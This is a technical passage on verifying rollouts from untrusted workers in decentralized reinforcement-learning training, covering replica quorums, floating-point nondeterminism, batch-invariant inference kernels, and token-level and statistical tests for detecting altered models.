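A trusted trainer that receives uploads privately can get most of the protection that hashes give against copying by keeping the uploads secret until the quorum closes. Hashes are more useful when the storage is public or the workers don't trust the trainer, and they also prevent a worker from changing its answer later. Neither method stops two workers from colluding by privately sharing their answers before they commit.

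### Waiting for the quorum

INTELLECT-2 suggests how much time replicas would have. In its run with shorter answers, the first file of rollouts arrived about 10 minutes after the 14-minute broadcast ended, and the trainer had enough verified rollouts for a batch about 22 minutes after it ended. In the run with longer answers, the batch took 29 minutes. The batches were therefore ready 36 to 43 minutes after the broadcast began. The trainer needed 21 or 22 minutes per step, so by then the policy had advanced by roughly two steps. The run's designers planned for this lag and called it two-step asynchrony.

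Those times include validation, which usually took less than a minute, but not time spent waiting for particular workers. INTELLECT-2 could fill a batch with whichever results arrived first, so a slow machine contributed less. A quorum, however, needs results from specific machines.

Suppose each worker has a 90% chance of returning its result in time. If the trainer sends out two replicas and needs both, it gets both results for 81% of tasks. With three replicas and a quorum of two, it gets at least two results for 97% of tasks, more than the 90% it would get from single copies. But this assumes the delays are independent. Replicas of one rollout contain the same text, so a 10,000-token answer slows all of them, and the third replica helps less than calculated.

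In INTELLECT-2's shorter run, requesting a tiebreaker after a mismatch would have added at least about 10 minutes, nearly half of a 22-minute training step. The extra worker would also have needed the original checkpoint. The relay servers kept only the last five versions, so a worker that didn't already have the old weights would have had less than two hours to download them.

Researchers haven't settled how much delay a run can tolerate. Jaghouar and colleagues found no harm from rollouts up to four steps old when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They suggest that delays of four or five steps could cover the time needed for validation as well as the broadcast, but they add that anything beyond two steps needs more study. Steps also differ between runs, and one INTELLECT-2 step contained eight updates to the weights. Miahi and Belilovsky had several trainers update separately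 while the workers kept using an old checkpoint. Their Qwen models stayed stable through eight updates, but a 3-billion-parameter Llama model became unstable beyond four. The trainers' weights were also drifting apart, so old rollouts may not be the only cause. An operator would have to measure the limit for a particular run before deciding how long a quorum may take.

If replicas must match exactly, the trainer can put any of the agreeing ones in the batch, because their tokens and rewards are identical. If the comparison allows small differences, the trainer should choose at random among the matching replicas, since always taking the earliest would let a cheating worker get its version into training by responding first. The batch doesn't need the workers' own probability estimates. INTELLECT-2 recomputed these on the training cluster because the inference software's values were numerically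 unstable.

A replica that arrives after the quorum has closed adds nothing to the batch, though the trainer can still check it and pay the worker, much as BOINC grants credit for late results. If the whole quorum is late, the trainer can keep the rollout for a later step or drop it. The grail network stores verified rollouts from several six-minute windows in a buffer, favors newer ones when it draws a batch, and deletes those that are too old. A trainer could add the rollout from a late quorum to such a buffer, labeled with its true age.

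A dropped rollout should count as missing, not as a failure with a reward of 0. Li and colleagues record why each session was aborted and remove it before forming a batch, so that the policy doesn't learn from infrastructure faults. Dropping late rollouts can still distort training, because long answers are the most likely to miss a deadline. If 3 of the 16 answers to a prompt never reach a quorum, the policy learns only from the 13 that finished sooner. Deadlines that grow with an answer's permitted length would reduce this bias, but the trainer would have to wait longer for the batch.

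## Why honest replicas disagree and what identical output costs

Two honest workers can run a task exactly as specified, with the same weights, prompt and sampling seed, and still return different answers because their graphics cards may round numbers differently. A rounding difference that changes one token usually changes the rest of the answer. A trainer that requires exact matches will then reject good rollouts and may fine the people who produced them. Special software can prevent most of these mismatches, but generation then takes anywhere from a few percent longer to several times as long.

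### Drawing the same random numbers

A shared sampling seed removes sampling randomness only if every machine turns the seed into the same draws. Gensyn, which is building a market for strangers' computing power, ran into this problem when it trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model whose every training step outsiders can repeat. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues explain in *OPEN-1B* (2026) that a CPU, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences from the same seed. An Nvidia GPU also splits random number generation across thousands of parallel threads, so which thread draws which number depends on how the program divided the work.

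Gensyn's solution was a counter-based generator, which calculates each random number directly from the seed and a position. In a rollout, the draw for the 300th token would depend only on the sampling seed and the number 300, not on which card the worker owned or what else the card was doing.

Each worker then uses the draw to pick a token from the policy's probabilities. The workers calculate those probabilities separately, so rounding can make them differ.

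### Why the order of addition matters

A computer keeps a fixed number of digits for each number and rounds off the rest. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) illustrates this with three-digit arithmetic, where adding 1230 and 23.4 gives 1250 because the exact answer, 1253.4, has too many digits to keep. The digits lost depend on the order of the additions. In the post's test, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

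A language model calculates the score of every possible next token from long sums. The software divides these sums among the graphics card's many cores, often in a way that depends on the batch size, here the number of requests the card processes together. In a large batch, each core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine their partial totals.

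Suppose a token's score is the sum of 10.0 and seven copies of 0.04, and the card keeps three digits.

- In a large batch, one core adds the numbers in order. 10.0 + 0.04 is 10.04, which rounds to 10.0. The same thing happens with every later 0.04, so the total is 10.0.
- In a small batch, two cores take four numbers each. The first core gets 10.0 again, but the second adds four copies of 0.04 and gets 0.16. The combined total is 10.16, which rounds to 10.2.

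The exact total is 10.28. A rival token with a score of 10.1 would win only in the large batch, even though both workers ran the correct model correctly.

Software has batch invariance if it gives a request the same result whether the request runs alone or in a batch with others. Ordinary software for running language models lacks this property. A worker's batch size also changes constantly, because some rollouts finish before others and new ones take their places.

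How the software splits up a single request can also affect the result. When the policy writes a token, it combines information from all the earlier tokens, and the software adds this up in blocks. Thinking Machines Lab gives an example with 128 tokens and blocks of 32. Handling all the tokens at once takes four blocks. If the software has already stored 80 tokens and handles the other 48 separately, it needs three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the rest. These five blocks group the numbers differently, so the sums can round differently.

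Several other differences between workers' machines have the same effect:

- **The type of card.** Some hardware calculates a × b + c in one step and rounds once, while other hardware multiplies, rounds, adds and rounds again. Apple's graphics cards treat extremely small numbers as zero, whereas Nvidia's keep them by default. Two cards from one manufacturer can also disagree. Gensyn's *Verde*, a short announcement of its checking system, gives Nvidia's A100 and H100 as an example.
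- **The number of cards.** A model that is too large for one card has to be split over several, which then combine their partial sums.
- **The software version.** An update can change how a program divides its sums, even if the model and hardware stay the same.

Thinking Machines Lab disputes the common explanation that honest replicas disagree because a graphics card's cores finish in an unpredictable order, so the card adds their results in a different order each time. It argues that this doesn't happen when a model generates text, because none of the operations involved depends on which core finishes first. The lab multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on one card and got exactly the same result each time.

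The order of addition is determined by the batch, the hardware and the software, so honest workers can match by keeping those the same or by using software whose results don't depend on them. If the order were random, they could never be sure of matching.

### How one token changes the rest

A rounding difference has no visible effect until it changes the choice of a token. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how close such choices can be. At one point in an answer, a reasoning model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under different running conditions, the same model gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, which made "have" the more likely token.

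A worker that always picks the most probable token would write "know" in the first case and "have" in the second. Sharing random draws doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a draw between 0 and 1 selects "know" if it falls below that word's probability, and "have" if it falls just above. Any draw between 0.4664 and 0.4975, such as 0.48, then selects "know" on the first machine and "have" on the second.

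After that, the two machines are working on different texts. The policy chooses each token based on everything it has written so far, so one machine continues from "know" and the other from "have". The answers may reach the same conclusion through different steps, or one may be right and the other wrong.

Two workers are more likely to choose different tokens at some point in a longer answer. Yuan and colleagues found that, on maths problems, the probability of the leading token typically varied by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points between running conditions when the model used the 16-bit format common in language models. If a shift of 0.3 points gives two workers a 0.3% chance of choosing different tokens at each step, they have about a 9% chance of producing identical 812-token answers. This is a rough estimate, because the real risk varies a lot from token to token.

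### Two measurements of honest disagreement

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The temperature was 0, so the model always picked the most probable token. It still produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". The most common text appeared 78 times.

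These figures put an upper limit on how often exact matching would have succeeded. Suppose a trainer had picked two of the 1,000 texts at random and compared them as replicas. If the first was one of the 78 identical copies, 77 of the remaining 999 texts would match it, a chance of 7.7%. No other text had more copies, so the overall chance of a match was at most 7.7%. Three replicas contain three pairs, so a quorum of two would have succeeded at most 23% of the time, even with every worker honest.

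The test used one prompt and one model, and shorter answers would have matched more often. Workers in a training run would also own different kinds of GPU, which would add a difficulty the test didn't cover.

Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of hardware directly. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five sets of maths and coding problems, again at temperature 0. Each model answered every question under 12 conditions, which combined two types of Nvidia card (the A100 and L40S), two or four cards, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests.

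They repeated the experiment in three number formats. FP32 uses 32 bits and is the most precise. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but BF16, the usual choice for language models, spends fewer of them on precision. The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the two reasoning models, were as follows:

| | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in accuracy, 30 competition problems (standard deviation, percentage points) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
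| Variation in answer length, same problems (standard deviation, tokens) | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| Competition problems with differing answers | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 500 easier maths problems with differing answers | 99.6% | 86% | 5.8% |
| Hard coding problems with differing answers | 100% | 100% | 24.4% |

The large variation in accuracy comes from a few problems. On A100 cards, the model solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 competition problems in BF16, depending on the batch size and number of cards. In FP32 it solved 13 every time. On the 500 easier problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was only about one percentage point, because some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Such changes can cancel out in a benchmark average, but not when a trainer compares individual rollouts.

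Yuan and colleagues counted a problem if any of its 12 answers differed from the others. Two workers chosen at random would therefore agree more often than the percentages of differing answers suggest, though the results don't show how much more often. Elsewhere, the paper gives a lower figure of 2.2% for the easier maths problems in FP32.

Models that did not write long reasoning were somewhat more consistent. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave differing answers to 90% of the easier maths problems in BF16 and 1.8% in FP32. Reinforcement learning for reasoning produces long answers, which are the hardest to reproduce.

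### Software that ignores the batch

To fix this, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a graphics card, so that they always add a request's numbers in the same order. The new multiplication kernel divides the work the same way for every batch size. The new kernel for attention, the step in which the policy looks back over earlier tokens, fixes the size of each piece of work instead of the number of pieces. It divides 1,000 stored tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whatever else is in the batch. An ordinary kernel might use four pieces of 250 at one moment and a different division later.

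With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

The new kernels were also slower. In a test on one card, an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels, and 42 seconds with a version that had a better attention kernel. The new kernels thus took 1.6 to 2.1 times as long, though Thinking Machines Lab had made little effort to optimize the code.

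Later measurements vary widely:

- According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a popular program for running language models, reduced the overhead to about 34%.
- In the tests for *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed reproducible output slowed down the ten others in its batch, and total output fell by 56%.
- In the tests for *CoRun* (2026), batch-invariant kernels cut output by up to 74%, which means that a worker would need almost four times as many cards to do the same work.

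Part of the slowdown comes from using one cautious kernel where ordinary software would choose the fastest for each batch. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. Results vary because the software switches between kernels, or changes their settings, as the batch changes. Their system fixes the few values that cause the switching and keeps the fast kernels. On models of 30 and 70 billion parameters, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the ordinary software, while existing reproducible modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. These are the developers' own results, but they suggest that the slowdown could become small.

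*LLM-42* and *CoRun* describe different ways to avoid the problem. *LLM-42* generates text with fast kernels, checks it against a reproducible calculation, and corrects any token that differs. It saves the most when only a few requests need reproducible output. That condition doesn't hold in training if the trainer hides which rollouts have replicas, because workers must then treat every rollout as one the trainer might compare. *CoRun* pads batches to standard shapes so that the ordinary kernels always divide the work in the same way.

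Exact reproducibility can also help training. The trainer usually recomputes the probability of each token in a rollout, and if its rounding differs from the worker's, the worker has in effect sampled from a slightly different policy. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, this mismatch eventually made the reward collapse. Training succeeded when the two calculations matched bit for bit, but it also succeeded with ordinary kernels and a standard statistical correction, so stable training may not require exact matching. Xin and colleagues also avoided a collapse by matching every probability, and their rollouts took only 3% longer per token.

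### What vLLM and SGLang offered in 2026

vLLM and SGLang are open-source programs that many projects use to generate text. Both now have a reproducible mode, and both leave it off by default.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced SGLang's deterministic mode soon after the Thinking Machines Lab post and built on the same kernels. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the mode also works with random sampling if the user supplies a seed, which is what replicated rollouts need. One restriction is that FlashInfer, one of SGLang's three attention programs, can't reuse stored work from prompts with a shared beginning when the mode is on. This reuse saves a lot of computing when 16 rollouts start from the same prompt, so a worker would choose one of the other two programs.

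vLLM's mode is still in beta. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, it supports Nvidia cards from the A100's generation onwards, as well as some AMD and Intel hardware, and its developers have tested it on models from more than a dozen families. Earlier in 2026 vLLM required an Nvidia card of the H100's generation or newer. That would have excluded the RTX 3090s that INTELLECT-2 accepted, so the wider support matters to a run that relies on volunteers' machines. Workers with Huawei's Ascend chips need to install an additional library, according to vLLM's instructions for that hardware.

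Neither mode fully guarantees identical results. The tests for *Vosti* (2026), a design for reproducible text generation with formal proofs, varied the batch size, how the software split prompts, and whether it reused earlier computation. Both programs produced different scores in some cases. A tiny difference in a score often leaves the chosen token unchanged, but it can change the choice when the top tokens have nearly equal scores.

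*Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, by the developer monishver11, describes another failure in one of vLLM's own tests. The test generates the same text in two ways, processing either one token or four at a time, and checks that the results are equal. With batch invariance switched on, it passed on other hardware but sometimes failed on Nvidia's L4 cards. An honest worker with an L4 could produce mismatched output in the same way. The trainer should therefore give every type of machine practice tasks and compare the results before a run starts, instead of assuming that the setting works.

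### Calculating with 32 bits

Higher numerical precision reduces disagreement by making rounding errors so small that they rarely change which token is selected. Yuan and colleagues' FP32 results covered different GPUs and batch sizes, whereas batch-invariant kernels address only variation caused by batching.

However, FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. A worker whose card can barely hold a model in BF16 couldn't run it in FP32. Yuan and colleagues therefore developed LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. It used 34% less memory than full FP32 and was nearly as consistent, with fewer than 3.4% of answers differing on the easier maths problems. The calculations are still in FP32, so LayerCast does much less to reduce the running time.

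FP32 makes disagreement rare but doesn't eliminate it. On hard coding problems, 24% of answers from the DeepSeek-Qwen model and 30% from its Llama counterpart differed somewhere among the 12 sets of conditions. Answers in these tests could run to 32,768 tokens, so even a rare mismatch had many chances to occur. With FP32, exact matching can accept most honest rollouts, but a single mismatch isn't proof of cheating.

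### Matching across different hardware

To guarantee identical results on different cards, the software has to control the order of every addition. Gensyn built a library called RepOps (reproducible operations) to do this. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes how RepOps multiplies two tables of numbers. Each entry in the result is a separate sum, so the card can calculate many entries at once. Within each sum, however, RepOps always adds the numbers in the same order. It gives up some of the card's speed so that every card rounds in the same way.

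The slowdown depends on the card and the model. Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with ordinary software, both using FP32. With RepOps, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 58% longer to generate text on an A100 and 218% longer on a T4, an older card with less memory. An 8-billion-parameter model took 98% longer on an A100 with more memory. FP32 itself takes about twice as long as BF16, so a worker that switched from ordinary BF16 to this version of RepOps might need roughly four times as long.

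That version supported only FP32 and one card per machine. By 2026 Gensyn had extended RepOps to large clusters, lower precision, ordinary processors and Apple cards. Donaghy and colleagues used it to train their 1.6-billion-parameter model and found that, on one machine with eight cards, it was 12.2 times slower than well-optimized ordinary software when both used BF16. Using 8-bit numbers in RepOps reduced the gap to 6.8 times, and spreading the work over six machines reduced it to about five. These figures are for training, which involves more kinds of operation than generating text, so they are only a warning about how much RepOps might slow rollouts.

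Supporting more hardware also holds every machine to the limits of the least capable one. Because Apple cards discard extremely small numbers, RepOps makes Nvidia cards and processors discard them too. A run that required exact matching between Nvidia cards and Macs would need many such compromises.

In exchange, any two workers can check each other, whatever hardware they own. Gensyn also uses exact reproducibility to settle disputes by recomputing a single operation, a method that belongs with the checks on single copies.

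### Giving replicas to matching machines

An approach with less overhead is to compare only similar machines, as BOINC does with its equivalence classes. For language models, a class would have to specify at least the type and number of cards, the number format, and the exact software version. Two identical machines may still have different batch sizes when they reach the same token, so they also need batch-invariant software or identical batches.

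Identical batches are possible in principle. *BlockLock* (2026) describes a method that fixes the size and shape of the batch and keeps the ordinary kernels. A trainer could apply the same idea by replicating whole groups of rollouts. For example, it could send the same 16 prompts and seeds to two workers with identical cards, and each worker would process only those 16, in one batch. The software should then divide the work the same way on both machines at every step, unless it rearranges the batch according to timing.

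The waste comes from answers that finish early. If the longest of the 16 answers has 10,000 tokens and the average has 4,000, the batch has room for 160,000 tokens but contains only 64,000 useful ones. Workers normally fill the empty places with new requests, but that would change the batch unless both workers added the same requests at the same step, so the trainer would have to include those additions in the task.

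Classes also divide the pool of workers. With 512 workers spread evenly over ten classes, a task can go to only about 51 of them. Rare card types may have too few owners to form a quorum. The trainer could turn those workers away or give them tasks that it checks in another way.

Workers would have to report their hardware, and some might lie. A worker that claims to have an A100 but uses another card will usually produce mismatches, so it gains little by lying. Collusion is a more serious reason for the trainer to verify hardware claims, because two dishonest workers could agree to claim the same rare hardware class in the hope of being paired.

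For a run with mostly similar cards, running replicas on matched machines with batch-invariant software looks like the best way to get exact matches. The extra computing might be as little as the few percent Xin and colleagues reported, or well over half with older software. FP32 and RepOps make more sense when the hardware is too varied to group into useful classes.

### When the environment is the cause

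None of these methods helps if the environment gives the policy different text on different machines. If two honest workers get different output from one command in every hundred, they have only about a 60% chance of getting through 50 commands without a difference. The main causes of these differences are time limits, unreliable tests, the network and clocks.

Limits on tokens and steps stop an attempt at the same point on fast and slow machines, but a program that the policy starts may run forever, so the task also needs a limit in seconds. That limit should be generous, especially because reproducible kernels slow some cards more than others. A worker that reaches it should report the timeout instead of giving the attempt a reward of 0. Li and colleagues limited both the number of turns and the time in their coding sessions.

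Unreliable tests can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code, for example because two parts of a program race to finish first. If correct code fails such a test 5% of the time, two workers that each run it once on that code will report different rewards 9.5% of the time. All workers need the same retry rules, since a worker that reruns failed tests will report more successes than one that doesn't.

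Programs can also print the same information in a different order on each run. Python changes how it hashes text whenever a program starts, which can reorder a printed set of words. Donaghy and colleagues avoided this hashing when shuffling their training data because it would have given each machine a different order. A task can fix Python's hash seed along with its other settings.

Honest replicas can disagree when a task uses the network, because a website may be down or may refuse requests from a worker that has made too many. Saved responses and fixed software images avoid most of these problems, but they limit what the policy can do.

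Clocks can make honest replicas disagree because dates appear in log messages, file listings and the names of temporary files. The environment can show every worker the same false time, or replace dates with a fixed label before the policy reads them. Removing the dates when the validator compares the results would be too late, because the policy may already have responded to them.

Li and colleagues audited 14,601 coding environments and marked 6.9% as invalid, mostly because the tasks were broken for everyone. They excluded tasks that failed consistently, but retried those with temporary infrastructure errors a limited number of times. The audit is therefore little help in finding tasks that usually work but sometimes fail, which are the ones that make honest replicas disagree. To find them, a trainer would have to replay the same recorded commands in each environment several times on different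 machines. The trainer would then drop or repair any task whose output changed.

The trainer can also take over part of the environment's work. For repository tasks, Li and colleagues extract the policy's changes to the code, apply them to a fresh copy and run the tests there. If the trainer did this on its own machines, two workers with identical changes would always receive the same reward. The trainer could run the policy's commands too, and send every replica the same saved output as long as their commands matched. Workers would then only generate text, and a mismatch could come only from the model's calculations or from cheating. However, the trainer would need enough CPUs to run thousands of sandboxes, and workers would have to wait for it to return the output of each command.

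## Comparing replicas that do not match exactly

Exact matching rejects good rollouts whenever honest machines round differently, and software that makes them round the same way runs more slowly. A trainer could instead accept replicas that are close enough, as SETI@home did when it allowed frequencies to differ by 0.1 Hz. But if two responses split at the 103rd token, the text after that is different, so the trainer can't measure how close the full responses are. It has to compare something else, such as each token choice, the statistics of many responses, or the final answers and rewards.

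### A tolerance for each token

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, who published *DiFR* in November 2025, apply the tolerance to each token. Their method, Token-DiFR, relies on the way most modern inference software picks tokens. The earlier example with "know" and "have" used one random draw between 0 and 1. vLLM and similar programs use a procedure called Gumbel-max sampling:

1. The model gives every possible next token a score, ℓ.
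2. The software uses the sampling seed to draw a random number, *g*, for every token. These numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve.
3. It multiplies each *g* by the temperature, *T*, and adds the result to the token's score.
4. It picks the token with the highest total.

This method selects each token with exactly its probability, so it is equivalent to ordinary sampling. Two workers with the same seed have the same values of *g*, so their totals can differ only if their scores differ.

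To check a worker's token, *t\**, the validator calculates its own totals and finds the token it would have picked, *t̂*. The Token-DiFR score is the gap between the two totals:

gap = (ℓ[*t̂*] + *T* · *g*[*t̂*]) − (ℓ[*t\**] + *T* · *g*[*t\**])

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the validator calculates these values:

| Token | ℓ | *g* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| know | 5.00 | 0.30 | 5.30 |
| have | 4.90 | 0.42 | 5.32 |
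| see | 2.00 | 1.10 | 3.10 |

The validator would pick "have". If the worker also returned "have", the gap is 0. If it returned "know", the gap is 0.02, which a rounding difference of 0.03 in one score would explain. If it returned "see", the gap is 2.22, which rounding would rarely produce.

Sampling settings often exclude unlikely tokens. If the worker returns a token that the validator's settings exclude, the gap is infinite, so the method caps it to stop one token from dominating the average.

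A single token provides very little evidence, because a wrong model usually picks the same token as the right one. The validator therefore averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the averages that honest machines produced in earlier tests.

### Replaying another worker's text

One worker can score another's rollout, so the validator doesn't have to be a special machine. In a technique called prefill replay, worker B feeds worker A's finished text through its own copy of the policy and calculates which token it would have chosen at each position, given the tokens A wrote before it. If B would have chosen a different 103rd token, it still uses A's token when it calculates the 104th, so the disagreement doesn't spread. B can process all the positions in a single pass, which is often three to five times faster than generating the text.

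In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, over 98% of tokens typically matched on replay. Even so, two honest workers would rarely write the same answer. If they have a 98% chance of agreeing on each token, the chance that they agree on 300 tokens in a row is 0.98^300, or about 0.2%.

How often two workers produce identical answers depends heavily on the rate at which their tokens differ. In tests with several models, *MarginGate* (2026) found that changing only the batch size altered between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens, counting only positions where the preceding text was still identical. At the lower rate, two workers would produce identical 300-token answers about 41% of the time, and at the higher rate about 2% of the time.

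The trainer could also let A and B both generate freely, then have each replay the other's text. Both answers might pass even if only one solves the problem, and the trainer then has to choose between them without looking at the rewards. Suppose the policy solves a problem 25% of the time and the two answers diverge near the beginning. If the trainer always kept a successful answer when it had one, it would record a success about 44% of the time.

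The trainer can save compute by comparing the two texts up to the first difference and calculating the totals only at that position. If the two tokens were nearly tied, rounding could explain the difference. But this leaves the rest of both answers unchecked. A cheat could generate honestly until it reached a near tie, choose the other token and finish the answer with a smaller model. Replaying the whole text would expose this.

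A lazy worker could also report a small gap without replaying anything. The trainer can catch some of these workers by occasionally sending them a text with known faults. If the trainer runs the replay itself, it is checking a single copy and no longer needs a second worker.

### What the token scores catch

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on two models with 8 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 2,000 chat prompts with up to 512 tokens per answer. The researchers then changed one setting at a time to imitate a faulty or dishonest worker. They used a wrong seed, 4-bit weights in place of 16-bit ones, a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0, or an 8-bit cache. (The cache holds what the model has already calculated about earlier tokens.)

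Each result for the 30-billion-parameter model is the chance that a batch of tokens from the faulty worker scores worse than a batch from an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
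| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

With 300 tokens, the score for detecting 4-bit weights was 0.999, but that score includes thresholds that would accuse many honest workers. When the researchers counted only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%, the score fell to 0.977, and it took 1,000 tokens to reach 1.000. Even at a 1% false-alarm rate, the check would reject about 41 honest rollouts from an INTELLECT-2 batch of 4,096.

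The wrong-seed result matters most for a training run because it addresses the cherry-picking that INTELLECT-2's checks could not stop. If the trainer fixes the seed, only one of a worker's attempts uses the right random numbers, and the others can be detected after about 100 tokens. A match rate of 85% is suspicious, since text from a wrong seed still matched on 76% to 85% of tokens when replayed, because the next token is often nearly certain whatever the random draw.

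The seed also makes Token-DiFR harder to evade. A simpler check measures how improbable the worker's tokens were on average. Karvonen and colleagues ran a 4-bit model at a slightly lower temperature, which brought that average back to the level of an honest worker. The simpler check then did little better than chance, but Token-DiFR still detected the 4-bit model.

Differences between honest machines cause more difficulty. The two smaller models matched on about 99% of tokens, whichever graphics card or software the researchers used. Qwen3-30B-A3B matched on 99.9% when both sides had the same type of card and the same software. This fell to 98% when one side split the model over four cards, 97% when one side used an older A100, and 95% when one side used Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM. The 4-bit model matched on 93%.

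The average gap was larger for the honest Hugging Face worker (0.06) than for the 4-bit worker (0.05). These averages leave out tokens that the validator's settings exclude, which made up 1.1% of the 4-bit text and 0.24% of the Hugging Face text. Karvonen and colleagues could still detect 4-bit weights and wrong seeds when they counted Hugging Face as honest, but the 8-bit cache became hard to detect. Restricting comparisons to one class of hardware and software, as BOINC does, restores most of the sensitivity.

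*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) examined which differences remain detectable when one side uses an A100 and the other an H100. Replacing one 4-bit format with another produced a signal about 27 times as strong as the noise. Changes in batch size or the number of cards were indistinguishable from the noise. This suits a trainer well because it must tolerate those changes but detect when a worker used the wrong weights.

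A high score shows that two machines did different calculations, but the cause may be innocent. Karvonen and colleagues sent the same 2,000 prompts to five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the services with high scores, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older conversation template, which probably explains much of the difference. Specifying a task's prompt as token numbers avoids this problem.

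Averages can also hide a short edit. If a worker plants an eight-token phrase in an 800-token answer and each of those tokens has a gap of 5, the average rises by only 0.05, which is less than the honest Hugging Face worker's average. But when the researchers ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on four H200 cards, only one token in a thousand had a gap above 0.72, so eight gaps of 5 in one answer would stand out. Averaging only the most extreme gaps also worked better on a simulated software fault that affected 1% of tokens. The validator should therefore check both the average and the largest gaps.

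Karvonen and colleagues recommend batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and note that this checks the worker's output as a whole, not each answer. A single 10,000-token reasoning rollout is long enough to judge by itself. An 812-token rollout can expose 4-bit weights but is too short to reveal subtler changes, so a worker could hide a few bad short rollouts in a batch of good ones.

The validator also has to know exactly how the worker's software samples tokens. The Token-DiFR experiments did not cover speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. The worker would have to record which tokens it accepted, so a run that uses Token-DiFR may have to forbid speculative decoding and lose some speed.

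### Comparing many answers at once

If workers don't share a seed, their answers will differ even when the machines match perfectly. The trainer can still test whether a worker's answers, taken together, look like samples from the right policy. This is a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of samples came from the same source.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test for customers who buy access to a model and want to know whether the seller has altered it. The customer gives the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy, several times each. The test measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where they have the same token. It then combines three averages:

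distance = similarity within the service's answers + similarity within the trusted answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups

If both groups come from the same model, answers from different groups are as similar as answers from the same group, so the distance between the groups is close to zero.

In a small example that compares only the first word of each answer, the trusted model starts 80% of its answers with "Let" and 20% with "We", while a substitute starts 60% with "Let" and 40% with "We". Two answers from the trusted model start with the same word 68% of the time, two from the substitute 52% of the time, and one from each 56% of the time. The distance is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. To check whether chance could explain such a distance, the test shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart.

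Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that each asked the model to continue a Wikipedia snippet, and collected 250 answers of up to 50 tokens from each side. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median success rate of 77.4% at detecting quantized weights and hidden watermarks. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights, a difference that a trainer would usually want to ignore. It always detected when one model had been replaced with another, except within the Llama family, where it succeeded about 75% of the time.

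The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some services were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been.

The test also detected, more than half the time, that a model had received 42 small training updates. This suggests it might catch a worker using an old checkpoint, though Gao and colleagues did not try it on reinforcement learning. Consecutive policies may be harder to tell apart because so few of their weights differ.

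Newer tests can detect a service that cheats only some of the time. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) report that when a service used another model for 10% of requests, their audit detected it after a few hundred requests. The audit also met its false-alarm target on all 26 services that ran the advertised model unmodified.

Services may recognize the test questions, however. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that a dishonest intermediary could send those questions to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. A trainer avoids this by testing the rollouts it intends to train on, because the worker then has no separate test questions to recognize.

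None of these tests can show whether to accept a particular rollout. A weaker model often writes an answer that the right policy could also have written, and without a seed there is no way to tell which model wrote it. A longer answer doesn't help, because the evidence in such an audit grows with the number of separate requests, according to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026). With Token-DiFR, however, each additional token in an answer adds evidence, because the seed determines which token the worker should have chosen.

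Delay is also a problem. In the earlier example with 512 workers and three replicas, each worker received 24 tasks per step, so collecting 250 answers from one worker would take more than ten steps, or almost four hours at INTELLECT-2's pace. By then the policy would have learned from most of them. The worker's tasks would also need to repeat the same prompts. These tests are therefore more useful for deciding which workers to drop or check more closely.

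### Gaia's search for outliers

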